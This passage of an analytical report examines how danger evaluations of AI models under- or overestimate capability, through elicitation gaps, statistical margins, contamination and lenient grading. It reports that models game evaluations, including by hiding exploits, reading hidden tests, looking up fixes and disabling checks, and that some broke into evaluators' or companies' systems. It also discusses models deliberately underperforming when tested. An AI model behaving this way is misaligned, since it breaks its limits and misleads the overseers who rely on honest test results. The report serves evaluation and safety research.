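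Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, measured how little training is needed to elicit them. Adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, with the rest of the model unchanged, recovered up to half of the gap in score between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Adjusting thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. An S-shaped (logistic) curve fits the relationship. A tester can't use such a curve to estimate how much capability remains unseen, because 100% on this scale is the fully fine-tuned model's score, which is also an observed score and may be too low.

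Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, and then the gain isn't evidence that the test missed an ability. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a way to distinguish new learning from existing ability. The method measures how much useful information the model absorbed by adding up how far its prediction error during training exceeds the error it eventually reaches on new data. According to *Bits That Count*, bringing out an ability the model already has takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it, sometimes only a few bits from one example.

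How much training a model needs before it shows a dangerous capability matters mainly because it indicates who could obtain that capability. If one example is enough, almost anyone with permission to fine-tune the model could obtain it, but if the model has to learn the skill from scratch, an attacker also needs good training data and the expertise to collect it.

### Whether a test can limit capability from above

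Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that no evaluation based on a model's behavior can establish an upper bound on its capabilities, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation was as good as possible. A model that fails today may succeed with further training, a better scaffold, or material in its prompt that teaches it a missing skill. They consider this a fundamental limitation that more thorough testing cannot remove.

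One approach is to treat the score as a lower bound and add a margin for gains that might come later. METR's 2024 example protocol did this, partly because outsiders might steal a model and improve it. The margin is hard to choose. One based on censored gaps would be too small, and one large enough to cover the Naptime case would stop almost every model.

The other reply is to limit the claim. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* separates what a human adversary could get out of a model from what the model might do by itself. In the first case, a team of testers stands in for the attackers, and the bound holds if the team is at least as capable as they are. For example, a hundred full-time contractors would outnumber the likely pool of lone terrorists and probably be more skilled. Redwood Research doesn't claim that such a team could match the whole community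 working with open models. It suggests repeating the tests as published methods improve and would allow a safety margin for imprecise elicitation.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle bound the risk of misuse, provided that evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. Evaluators might manage this by testing versions of the model without safety training, or by fine-tuning it for the dangerous task. But Barnett and Thiergart think that current evaluations are very likely to fall short, that a state could match the evaluators' skill, and that evaluators lose their advantage if anyone steals or publishes the model's parameters.

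The remaining disagreement is over how to tell whether the evaluators are good enough. Their number and qualifications aren't sufficient evidence. CyberSecEval 2 reported a score of 5% where another set-up reached 71%, though presumably nobody had overlooked an easy improvement on purpose. A laboratory would have better evidence if a second team, with the attackers' resources and no knowledge of the first team's methods, tried to beat the first team's scores on several models and repeatedly gained little. The gaps between the two teams' scores would also add to the record.

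Barnett and Thiergart's claim holds for capability under unlimited effort. It also holds for a model whose parameters are public, because nobody can withdraw the model when someone finds a better scaffold. The claim is too strong for a model that runs on a company's own servers and whose clearance lasts a few months and covers a stated kind of attacker. In that case, *s*(*r*\*) is a definite quantity, and if testers measure it by applying *r*\*, the elicitation gap is zero.

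### Choosing the reference effort

That definition lets a developer easily make its margin look adequate by naming a weak attacker, testing with that attacker's effort and reporting no gap. The reference effort therefore needs as much justification as the threshold, and the developer should settle it before seeing the scores.

The token limit is the easiest part of a test to set, because tokens are cheap. AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At $10 a run and a success rate of 5%, an attacker would pay about $200 per success, assuming failed attempts had no other cost. Almost any attacker could afford that, so a laboratory that tests with 2 million tokens can't defend its limit by saying it is worried only about amateurs. In a study of seven models on two simulated attacks, AISI found that increasing the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens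 improved performance by up to 59%, and noted that using more tokens takes no particular technical skill.

Scaffolds are harder, because a good one contains some of its builder's knowledge. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one ARC-AGI-3 game with a scaffold hand-made for that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet rules out scaffolds made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use. That rule makes sense for a test of general intelligence, but a danger test should include the hand-made scaffold if the attacker of concern could build one for his target. A professional criminal group probably could. A novice could not, but he could use a good scaffold once someone published it.

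The reference effort also depends on how attackers can access the model. If they can only send requests to a company's servers, it includes jailbreaks and perhaps fine-tuning through the company's service. Bowen and colleagues point out that researchers have often evaded the safeguards on such services. If the parameters are public, the reference effort includes unrestricted fine-tuning and whatever methods people invent later.

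When the concern is a model that acts by itself, evaluators can't base the reference effort on a human attacker's resources. Barnett and Thiergart fear that a misaligned system (one whose aims conflict with its developers') might use abilities that its evaluators never found. Redwood Research's approach is to test a substitute model built to be at least as dangerous as the real one. Whether the substitute is that dangerous depends on how training affects the model, so evaluators can't determine it by comparing budgets and skills.

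## Why elicitation error changes from model to model

Once a developer has chosen a reference effort, it can apply that effort to its earlier models and record how much each original test missed. To turn those gaps into a margin for the next model, it has to assume that the next gap is exchangeable with them. This assumption is doubtful because the gap depends on how much a model gains from more tokens and better tools, and developers keep training new models to gain more from both.

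### An old margin on a new model

Suppose the gaps on past models follow a normal distribution with an average of 10 points and a standard deviation of 5, and the record is so long that the developer knows both figures precisely. The one-sided 95% margin is

10 + 1.645 × 5 = 18.2 points

Now suppose the next model makes better use of extra effort, so its gap averages 16 points with the same standard deviation. The old margin is less than half a standard deviation above the new average, so the chance that the gap exceeds the margin rises from 5% to 33%.

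Choosing a stricter quantile helps, but may not be enough. The 99% margin on the old record is 21.6 points, and the new model's gap would exceed it 13% of the time instead of 1%. The developer would need a margin of 24.2 points to bring the risk back to 5%. A longer record of old models can't reveal the need for this larger margin, because in this example the developer already knows everything about them. The risk can also rise without a change in the average. If the average stayed at 10 points and the standard deviation doubled, the gap would exceed the old record's 95% margin 21% of the time.

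### Newer models gain more from larger budgets

Until late 2025, evaluators had some reason to use small token budgets. In its study with the security company Irregular, AISI explains that many earlier models lost track of their work, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long tasks, so extra tokens mostly raised the cost. Models released from November 2025 onwards could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Older models also improved with larger budgets, but by less. A developer that compiled its record in mid-2025 would probably have concluded that its token limit hardly mattered.

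McFadyen and colleagues compared model generations more formally. They publish rank correlations between a model's release date and how much it gains from each tenfold increase in tokens once it has begun to solve tasks, but they don't publish each model's gap. A correlation of 1 means the newer model gained more in every possible pair, and 0 means newer models gained more as often as they gained less. The table also gives the correlation between release date and score at the full budget. The last column gives an estimate of the rise, from the oldest model to the newest, in the share of tasks a model could solve in at least two runs.

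| Benchmark | Release date and gain per tenfold increase | Release date and score at full budget | Rise in share of tasks solved (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's short cyber tasks | 0.94 | 0.94 | 48.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.60 | 0.87 | 24.8 |
| FrontierMath | 0.60 | 0.87 | 63.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.20 | 0.41 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.07 | 0.73 | 18.8 |
| HealthBench | −0.07 | 0.07 | 9.7 |

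The evidence is strongest for cyber tasks, which were tested on ten models. In almost every pair of those models, the newer one gained more. The other benchmarks have only six models each. With six models, a correlation of 0.60 means that the newer model gained more in 12 of the 15 pairs, and a random ordering would produce a correlation at least that high about 7% of the time. On the last three benchmarks there is little sign that newer models gain more.

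For a cyber threshold, a rise in how much models gain from a larger budget is enough to produce the shift in the example. If a laboratory tests with a tenth of the reference budget, and the gain from a tenfold increase in budget rises from 10 points to 16 between model generations, the average gap also rises from 10 points to 16.

Expressing the gap as a ratio doesn't make it stable either. For models from the past year, AISI's trend in the length of task that models complete with 80% reliability is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. If the length doubles every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, it doubles about every 2.9 months at the larger one, so the ratio of the larger-budget length to the smaller-budget length nearly triples in a year. If a developer measured that ratio a year ago and multiplied its current small-budget results by it, its estimates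 would be too low by a factor of almost three.

Some gaps are smaller for newer models, however. In the main experiment by McFadyen and colleagues, splitting a token budget among ten separate attempts helped newer models less on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT‑5.2, GPT‑5.4 and Opus 4.6 even did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. A laboratory that gives each model a single long run therefore probably misses less capability on newer models than on older ones, while a laboratory with a small token budget misses more. AISI adds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite, so a test of one narrow skill may not follow the general trend.

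Gaps also vary a lot among models of similar age. McFadyen and colleagues report an average gain of 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, "plus or minus 10.4", but don't define the 10.4. If it is the standard deviation across models, a 95% margin that assumes a normal distribution would be about 29 points, without any allowance for drift.

### Scaffolds that matter for some models and not for others

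METR (2026) used its software tasks to test whether the coding tools that AI companies sell get much more out of a model than an evaluator's own scaffold, as many people expect. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial tool, and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It ran GPT‑5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, a scaffold that generates several possible actions at each step, rates them and carries out the best.

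Neither commercial tool was clearly better than METR's own scaffolds. METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of its data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them, which is nearly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so if there was a difference, it probably favored Triframe. Earlier checks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 and GPT‑5.1-Codex-Max also found no major improvement. METR notes that its versions of the commercial tools were still rough, and that people mostly use these tools interactively, while its tasks give the model no human help. GPT‑5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, although there was no user.

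A developer with only these results would estimate that its choice of scaffold has almost no effect on scores. A safety margin based on that estimate would be far too small for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, where two harnesses gave scores 37 points apart. The better scaffold also seems to depend on the model. METR's preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so a developer that uses the same scaffold for both would underestimate one model more than the other.

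METR also tested whether Claude Code would do better with more tokens. Raising the budget for Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the length of task the model could complete. Yet Opus 4.5 is one of the ten models still improving on AISI's cyber tasks at 50 million tokens. The two organizations used different tasks and scaffolds, and it isn't clear which difference explains the contrast. Either way, a gap measured on one kind of task is poor evidence about the same model's gap on another.

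### Models from one family

Developers usually release models in families, such as Anthropic's Opus series, whose members share much of their training data and methods. Models in the same family are therefore likely to have similar elicitation gaps, so each additional one adds less to the record than a model from outside the family would.

For *n* models in families of *m*, with a correlation *ρ* between the gaps of any two models in the same family, the effective number of independent models is

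*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

If 40 models fall into 8 families of 5, and gaps within a family have a correlation of 0.6, the 40 gaps are equivalent to 40/3.4, or about 12, independent ones. This formula is exact for estimating an average and only a rough guide for a quantile, but it shows how much confidence a developer can lose. With 40 independent gaps, a margin equal to the largest would cover 95% of future gaps with 87% confidence. With 12, the confidence drops to 46%.

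Testing more models from the same families hardly helps. With 50 models in each of the 8 families, the record would have 400 entries but an effective number of only 13. The main experiment by McFadyen and colleagues uses six models from two families, which at the same correlation would have an effective number below three.

The correlation can be useful if the next model belongs to a family already in the record. Suppose gaps in general average 10 points with a standard deviation of 5, but five earlier members of this family averaged 16. With a correlation of 0.6, the best estimate for the next member is 15.3 points with a standard deviation of 3.4, which raises the 95% margin from 18.2 to 20.9 points. This works only if the new model resembles the earlier members, and models in the same family can differ. Among the Opus models that McFadyen and colleagues tested, Opus 4 stopped improving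 on FrontierMath at a smaller budget than its successors generally did.

### Models that underperform on purpose

The gaps described so far all come from testers doing too little, but a model might also recognize that it is being tested and perform worse on purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that AI systems are typically aware when they are being tested, and that they behave better in tests of their conduct. It warns that capable models may also limit their performance in other evaluations. METR runs automated monitors to look for this.

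When a model underperforms deliberately, the gaps measured on earlier, cooperative models don't limit how large its gap can be. If a model could solve 70% of the tasks but deliberately solves only 20%, its gap is 50 points, even if none of the last twenty models had a gap above 15. The size of the gap depends on what the model is trying to achieve, not on how many tokens earlier models needed. A model that knew the threshold and the margin could aim for a score just low enough to pass, and a wider margin would only make it aim lower.

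Before applying any statistical margin, a developer therefore needs separate evidence that the model is making a real effort. Monitoring the model's reasoning might provide some. Fine-tuning the model on good examples might provide more, since it recovered most of the hidden ability in the experiments with password-locked models. In those experiments, however, researchers had hidden the ability themselves.

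### Weighting recent or similar models

For cooperative models, the simplest fix is to rely more on past models that resemble the next one. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) shows how to do this with conformal prediction. The tester gives each past gap a weight *w_i* between 0 and 1, and gives the unknown next gap a weight of 1 and a value of infinity. The tester then takes the required quantile of the weighted list. If gaps drift gradually, the weights can shrink by a fixed percentage with each step back in time.

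The tester must fix the weights before looking at the gaps. The guarantee no longer holds if a developer examines its record and then decides that the model with the largest gap was unrepresentative.

Low weights can also make a short record insufficient for a finite margin. At 95% coverage, the weights of the past models must total at least 19. Twenty equally weighted models narrowly meet this threshold, but if each model's weight is 1% lower than that of the model after it, the total falls to 18.0 and the margin becomes infinite. If weights fall by 10% with each older model, even 90% coverage has no finite margin, however long the record.

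Giving older errors less weight can widen the margin. In the invented record of twenty errors, the 90% margin was 12 points. If the weights shrink by 5% with each older model, the margin rises to 15 points, even though the 15-point error is one of the older entries. The weighting makes that error count for less, but it reduces the total weight of the other errors by even more, and the margin has to allow for the lost evidence.

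Barber and colleagues also prove how much coverage a shift can cost:

coverage ≥ 1 − *α* − Σ *w̃_i* · *d_i*

Here *w̃_i* is the weight of past model *i* divided by the sum of all the weights, including the weight of 1 for the next model. The distance *d_i* measures how much the joint distribution of the errors changes if model *i* and the next model swap places. It is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the errors are exchangeable, every *d_i* is zero and the full guarantee holds.

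In the shifted example, each distance is about 0.60. With twenty equally weighted past models and a target of 95%, the bound guarantees only 37% coverage. Actual coverage, with the margin set at the largest past gap, is about 72%. The bound is often far too pessimistic because it has to hold for every possible kind of shift, including much worse ones. The guaranteed coverage falls below 90% as soon as the average gap has moved by half a point.

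A developer could calculate the bound only if it knew the distribution of the new model's gap, and then it could set the margin directly. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that the result is meaningless when the distances are large. They think that rough knowledge, for example that drift is gradual, is enough to choose sensible weights. That seems right for electricity demand, one of their test cases, but the change that AISI and Irregular describe was more like a break. Seven of the ten models in AISI's cyber record date from November 2025 or later. If only those seven resemble the next model, the largest of their gaps covers the next model's gap with a probability of at most 7/8. AISI could not tell whether two still newer models that exceeded its trend were an isolated break or the start of faster progress, so a developer choosing weights now would have to guess.

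Barber and colleagues contrast their method with another that weights by similarity. If large models are rare in the record but the next model is large, the tester can weight the large ones more heavily, in proportion to how much more common they are among future models than in the record. This assumes that a model's gap still depends on its size in the same way as before, and that the tester knows the proportions accurately. The first assumption fails if a new training method lets models of every size make better use of tokens. Weighting also can't help with a type of model that the record doesn't contain.

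### Adjusting the margin after each miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about how errors change. They let the bound respond to its own record of success. If *α* is the acceptable miss rate and *α_t* is the rate that the tester uses to set the margin for case *t*, the rule is

*α_(t+1)* = *α_t* + *γ*(*α* − miss_*t*)

where miss_*t* is 1 if the true value fell outside the bound and 0 if it didn't, and *γ* sets the size of each step. With a 5% target, every miss lowers *α_t* by 0.95*γ*, which widens the margin, and every success raises it by 0.05*γ*, which narrows it. One miss therefore counts for as much as 19 successes.

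Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on daily stock-market volatility, using the most recent 1,250 trading days to calculate each bound. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the coverage of a fixed conformal bound fell far below the 90% target during the 2008 financial crisis, while the coverage of the adaptive bound stayed close to it.

Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 for data that arrived every trading day, but new AI models arrive much less often. With that step size, the first miss in the shifted example would widen the margin from 18.2 points to 18.5. If the developer kept calculating quantiles from the old gaps, the margin would on average reach only 18.9 after ten new models, although it needs to be 24.2. A step size of 0.05 would widen it to 24.0 after one miss. But a second miss immediately afterwards would make the margin infinite, and no model could pass until the bound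 had covered 19 more models.

The rule is guaranteed to work only in the long run. After *T* cases, the share of misses differs from the target by at most

(max(*α*₁, 1 − *α*₁) + *γ*) / (*Tγ*)

where *α*₁ is the starting rate. Starting from 5%, a developer would need 400 models to be sure of a miss rate of 10% or less with the larger step size, and more than 3,800 with the smaller one. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee, because it concerns average coverage over the whole stream of cases and not coverage of the next one. For large shifts of an unknown kind, though, the other extensions of conformal prediction that it covers offer no guarantee that a tester could rely on.

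A more serious problem for danger tests is that the rule widens the margin only after a miss. If the gaps on successive models rise from 10 points to 17 and all stay within a margin of 18.2, the rule counts each one as a success and narrows the margin just as it is about to fail. Gibbs and Candès also recalculate the quantile from recent cases, which would catch some of this drift, but a developer has few recent cases. By the time a miss widens the margin, the developer has already cleared a dangerous model, whereas a miss in predicting stock prices does only a day's harm.

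The developer also has to notice the miss, which means someone must test the cleared model hard enough to show that its true capability was above the bound. If nobody does, the rule counts the model as a success and narrows the margin for the next one. Adaptive updating therefore suits a company that retests every model soon after clearing it, while access is still restricted, but is dangerous for a company that waits for outsiders to find its mistakes.

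### Measuring the new model itself

The other repairs use the new model's own results, so they don't have to assume that it resembles earlier models. The one that needs less compute, which AISI and Irregular suggest, is to run the model at several token budgets smaller than the reference budget and extrapolate, using the rough rule that each doubling of tokens adds the same number of points. If a model scores 30% with 5 million tokens and 36% with 10 million, it gains 6 points per doubling. A reference budget of 100 million tokens is 3.3 doublings above 10 million, so the extrapolated score is 56%.

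The further we extrapolate, the more a small error in the slope affects the result. If the 6-point gain has a standard error of 2 points, the extrapolated gain has a standard error of 6.6 points, and a one-sided 95% bound that accounts only for this uncertainty is about 67%.

Extrapolation assumes that the line stays straight and that the attacker uses the same scaffold as the testers. If the curve flattens, the extrapolated score is too high, which does no harm when deciding whether a model is dangerous. A curve that steepens is worse because it makes the extrapolated score too low. No model succeeded on AISI's simulated network with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who extrapolated the completion rate from smaller budgets would have predicted zero. The number of steps completed would have been a better guide. AISI still lists how to predict high-budget results from runs with smaller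 budgets as an open question.

Evaluators can use task length as a rough check on whether the test budgets were large enough to extrapolate from. AISI finds that the fewest tokens any model needs for a task scale with the time a skilled human would take, to a power of about 0.7 to 1. A 20-hour task should therefore need roughly 8 to 20 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. If the danger threshold concerns 20-hour attacks and the largest test budget is barely enough for tasks of an hour or two, the curve provides little information about the threshold.

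A developer that extrapolates can still learn from past models by recording how far off each extrapolation was, instead of how large each gap was. These errors are likely to be more stable than the gaps, because the slope already reflects how well each model uses tokens. If the rise from 10 to 16 points in the example came entirely from a steeper curve, extrapolation would account for it on the first new model.

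The most reliable fix is to apply the full reference effort to each new model and measure its gap again. For tokens, this is cheap. At about $10 a run, five runs on each of the 71 tasks in AISI's cyber suite would cost about $3,600. The same runs would also let evaluators compare model generations over the same wide range of budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend.

Better scaffolds take skilled people weeks to build and adjust, so a laboratory may be able to make the full effort on only some of its tasks. Suppose it picks 30 tasks at random and the extra effort raises the success rate on them by 16 points. If each task is scored as solved or not, and the model still solves every task it solved before, the one-sided 95% bound on the gap is about 27 points. With 100 tasks it would be about 22. The margin from 30 tasks is much wider than the old record's 18.2 points, but it applies to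 the model being tested.

Re-measurement assumes that the testers can match the reference actor and finish before the decision. It also gives the developer a way to check its record of past gaps. If twenty past gaps and the next two are exchangeable, the first new gap has a 1 in 21 chance of being the largest so far. If it is, the second has a 1 in 22 chance of being larger still, so both should happen only once in 462 times. A developer that sees this should stop using the old record to set margins.

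## Errors that make a model look more capable than it is

Some errors make a model look more capable than it is, unlike an elicitation gap, which makes it look less capable. A model can get credit for a task by breaking the rules, remembering the answer, or being graded too leniently. A flawed analysis can also turn sound scores into an estimate that is too high. These errors are negative in sign, and they do harm when someone relies on the model for a job or uses it as the standard for accepting another model.

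### Rule-breaking that counts as success

METR summarizes a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol but could not get a usable figure. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests, and in another task it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

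METR's estimate depends almost entirely on how it scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | What the treatment assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) | Sol could not have succeeded within the rules |
| Discard | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | Sol would have done about as well as in its other attempts |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | Sol would have succeeded within the rules every time |

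The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every 4.2 months, as AISI calculated from METR's data, the gap equals about 19 months of progress. None of the assumptions is convincing, because a model that takes a shortcut hasn't shown whether it could have done the work. Even discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

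METR considers none of the three values robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. Those scores may be inflated too, but that would not undermine a conclusion that Sol is below a danger threshold. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

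AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* shows that the problem extends beyond Sol. AISI used a language model to check records of its cyber tests for actions outside the task's scope or against its rules, and found that every model it analyzed had attempted to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates as 14.1% of runs for GPT‑5.4, 12.6% for GPT‑5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT‑5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Each model had 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

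These are rates of attempts, and many attempts fail. The detected attempts could have inflated GPT‑5.4's score by at most 14.1 points, and only if every one had succeeded unnoticed. The monitor may have missed others, so AISI treats the rates as lower bounds. AISI also reviews the records by hand for its published capability results, and to its knowledge no successful cheating remains in those results. Asking the models would not have been enough, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Reading their reasoning has limits too, because Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of cheating cases, according to The Decoder.

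Successful cheating was rarer in an earlier search by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Hamin and Edelman report that it occurred in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a similar share on SWE-bench Verified and 4.8% on an internal test of exploiting known software flaws. Such averages can hide differences between models. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found that o4-mini had passed five of 498 tasks with code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the problem, for example by disabling a check. It found no such cases for the other four models. This kind of cheating therefore raised the five models' scores by an average of 0.2 percentage points, but it raised o4-mini's by one point, which matters when a developer compares o4-mini with one of the others.

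Some newer results are much worse. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an audit published by the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain found that Opus 4.8 Max had looked up the existing fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro. If a model scored 80% with the same share of lookups, it would have worked out the answer itself on only about 30% of the tasks. The lookups could have added at most about 50 points, because the model could presumably have solved some of the other tasks without looking.

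### When cheating is itself a dangerous skill

Attackers don't follow a tester's rules, and some of this cheating is hacking. In one AISI test that a set-up mistake had made impossible, the model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. AISI says this could have worked if those systems had been less secure. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* reports that in July, OpenAI agents went further and broke into a real company during a cyber test. It would be wrong to record such a run only as a failed exercise and conclude that the model is less dangerous.

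But counting every cheating attempt as a success would be wrong too. If a model finds the answer to a 20-hour task in ten minutes, it has not done 20 hours of skilled work, so METR's figure of over 270 hours doesn't measure Sol's skill at hacking. When a model looks up a published solution, we learn little about what it could do against a target nobody has written about. In CAISI's test of known software flaws, GPT‑4o was supposed to crash a server with a specially made request, but instead it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding. That is harmful, but it takes much less skill than the exploit under test.

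Evaluators should record both that the model did not complete the assigned task within the rules and what it did instead. A security expert should then compare what it did with the danger threshold. If the shortcut would work against the real targets covered by the threshold, it belongs in the estimate of dangerous capability. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* warns that rules which forbid legitimate strategies can make a test underestimate what a model would do in a realistic setting. Someone deciding whether to rely on the model for a job should count the run as a failure whether or not the shortcut would work against real targets.

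### Problems the model has already seen

A model can also solve a test problem because the problem or its solution was in its training data. Evaluators call this contamination. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI used GPT‑5 to question three models from different companies about the benchmark's problems. All three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. GPT‑5.2, for example, produced the correct code change from a short fragment of the task description.

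The same audit found errors that lower scores. OpenAI examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. It judged that 59.4% of them had serious flaws, mostly tests that reject correct answers. One test requires a specific function name that isn't in the problem description, so a programmer could fix the bug properly and still fail.

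These two errors interact. About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed, so a model that failed all of them could score at most about 84%. Yet Vals AI lists three models above 96%, so each must have passed more than 60 of the 82. A model may sometimes guess an unstated requirement, but remembering it is easier, and OpenAI found that models which had seen the problems were more likely to succeed. The same flawed test can therefore lower one model's score and provide evidence that another has memorized the answer. The January 2026 forecast for simple scaffolds appeared to underestimate progress by 23 points, and contamination may also account for some of that gap.

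OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The flaws again go in both directions and include tests that reject good solutions and tests that check too little and accept incomplete ones. Human reviewers considered insufficient checking the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, while OpenAI's automated review put the figure at 4.1%.

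*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) compared models' results on an old public benchmark of hacking puzzles with their results in live competitions that used unpublished puzzles. Three models, now old, solved 14.4% of the public puzzles and 6.3% of the live ones, but the live puzzles may have been harder. A second experiment avoided this problem by using the same public puzzles with and without an instruction to ignore any prior knowledge of them. With the instruction, the success rate of two models fell from 13.6% to 9.7%, although a difference of 14 solutions out of 360 could be due to chance. The instruction may also have discouraged the models from using general knowledge that a real attacker would want them to use.

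A model can do better on public tasks without having seen the answers. When METR (2026) removed the public tasks from its suite, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR found no sign of memorization in simple checks. Almost all of the difference came from a few public tasks of a kind that suits Opus 4.6.

### Lenient grading

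An automatic grader can also accept work that a human expert would reject. METR (2026) asked four people who maintain open-source software to review 296 AI-written fixes to SWE-bench Verified problems. The maintainers did not know whether an AI or a human had written each fix. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68 to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing. The models' scores were on average 24 points lower than those from the automatic grader with this adjustment, and 35 points lower without it.

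Whether those 24 points are an overestimate depends on what the score is used for. Maintainers rejected some fixes because they broke other code or did not solve the problem, and others because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. A hospital that has to maintain the code should care about all of these faults. An attacker needs a program that works once, so a danger test should ignore faults of style. METR also thinks that better prompting, or a chance to revise after feedback, might remove many of the faults. Part of the difference may therefore be an elicitation gap, in which case the maintainers' lower score underestimates the models' ability to write acceptable code.

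### Modelling choices

Even with correct scores, a tester has to choose how to summarize them. To calculate a time horizon, METR fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths:

*p(t)* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a human would take, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until March 2026, METR's software penalized large values of *β*, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, a shallower curve tends to cross 50% at a longer task length, because METR has few very long tasks to constrain the far end of the curve. Correcting the mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which is equivalent to roughly six weeks of progress at a doubling time of 4.2 months.

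The same mistake generally made 80% time horizons too low. On this curve, the 80% horizon is

*h* · (1/4)^(1/*β*)

so a smaller *β* reduces it. One mistake could therefore overestimate a model for someone using the 50% horizon and underestimate it for someone whose danger threshold requires 80% reliability.

The curve used to estimate a model's time horizon can have strange effects. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. The few failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower. Other reasonable curves lower recent estimates of the 50% horizon by up to 35%.

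METR also has only rough estimates of how long many tasks take a human. It has probably overestimated the length of the tasks that appear longest, and correcting for this might reduce the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. Most of these changes stay within METR's published intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction.

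### Why these errors do not offset the elicitation gap

Let *g* be the elicitation gap and *i* the inflation from cheating, contamination and lenient grading. Leaving chance aside, the error is

*e* = *g* − *i*

Suppose a tester believes that the gap could be as large as 12 points and the inflation as large as 6. Subtracting one from the other gives a margin of 6, which could be too small. The inflation might be zero for this model, and its true capability could then be 12 points above its score.

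The two errors have different causes, so a large gap doesn't imply large inflation. The gap depends on tokens, tools and training, while inflation depends on loopholes, published answers and graders. In AISI's cyber tests, newer models nearly always gained more from larger token budgets, but AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. One model could also cheat on some tasks and deliberately underperform on others.

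Even when the errors do cancel, the total can hide what matters. Take an invented test with 100 tasks, where the danger threshold concerns only the long attacks:

| Tasks | Solved with reference effort | Recorded as solved | Cause of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 short exercises | 40 | 52 | The model found 12 answers online |
| 20 long attacks | 14 | 2 | The token budget was too small |
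| All 100 | 54 | 54 | |

The overall error is zero, so this test would look perfect in a record of overall errors. But on the long attacks, the model's true success rate is 70% and the test recorded 10%. No margin of ordinary size would cover that 60-point gap, and the inflated score on the exercises would give the tester no reason to look for a problem.

Testers can subtract inflation that they find in the model's own results. If a review shows that 6 points of a 44% score came from cheating, they correct the score to 38% and add the 12-point margin to that. The margin may then be too small, though, because the model might have solved those tasks properly if no shortcut had existed. Closing the loophole and rerunning the tasks is better.

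### Comparing two models

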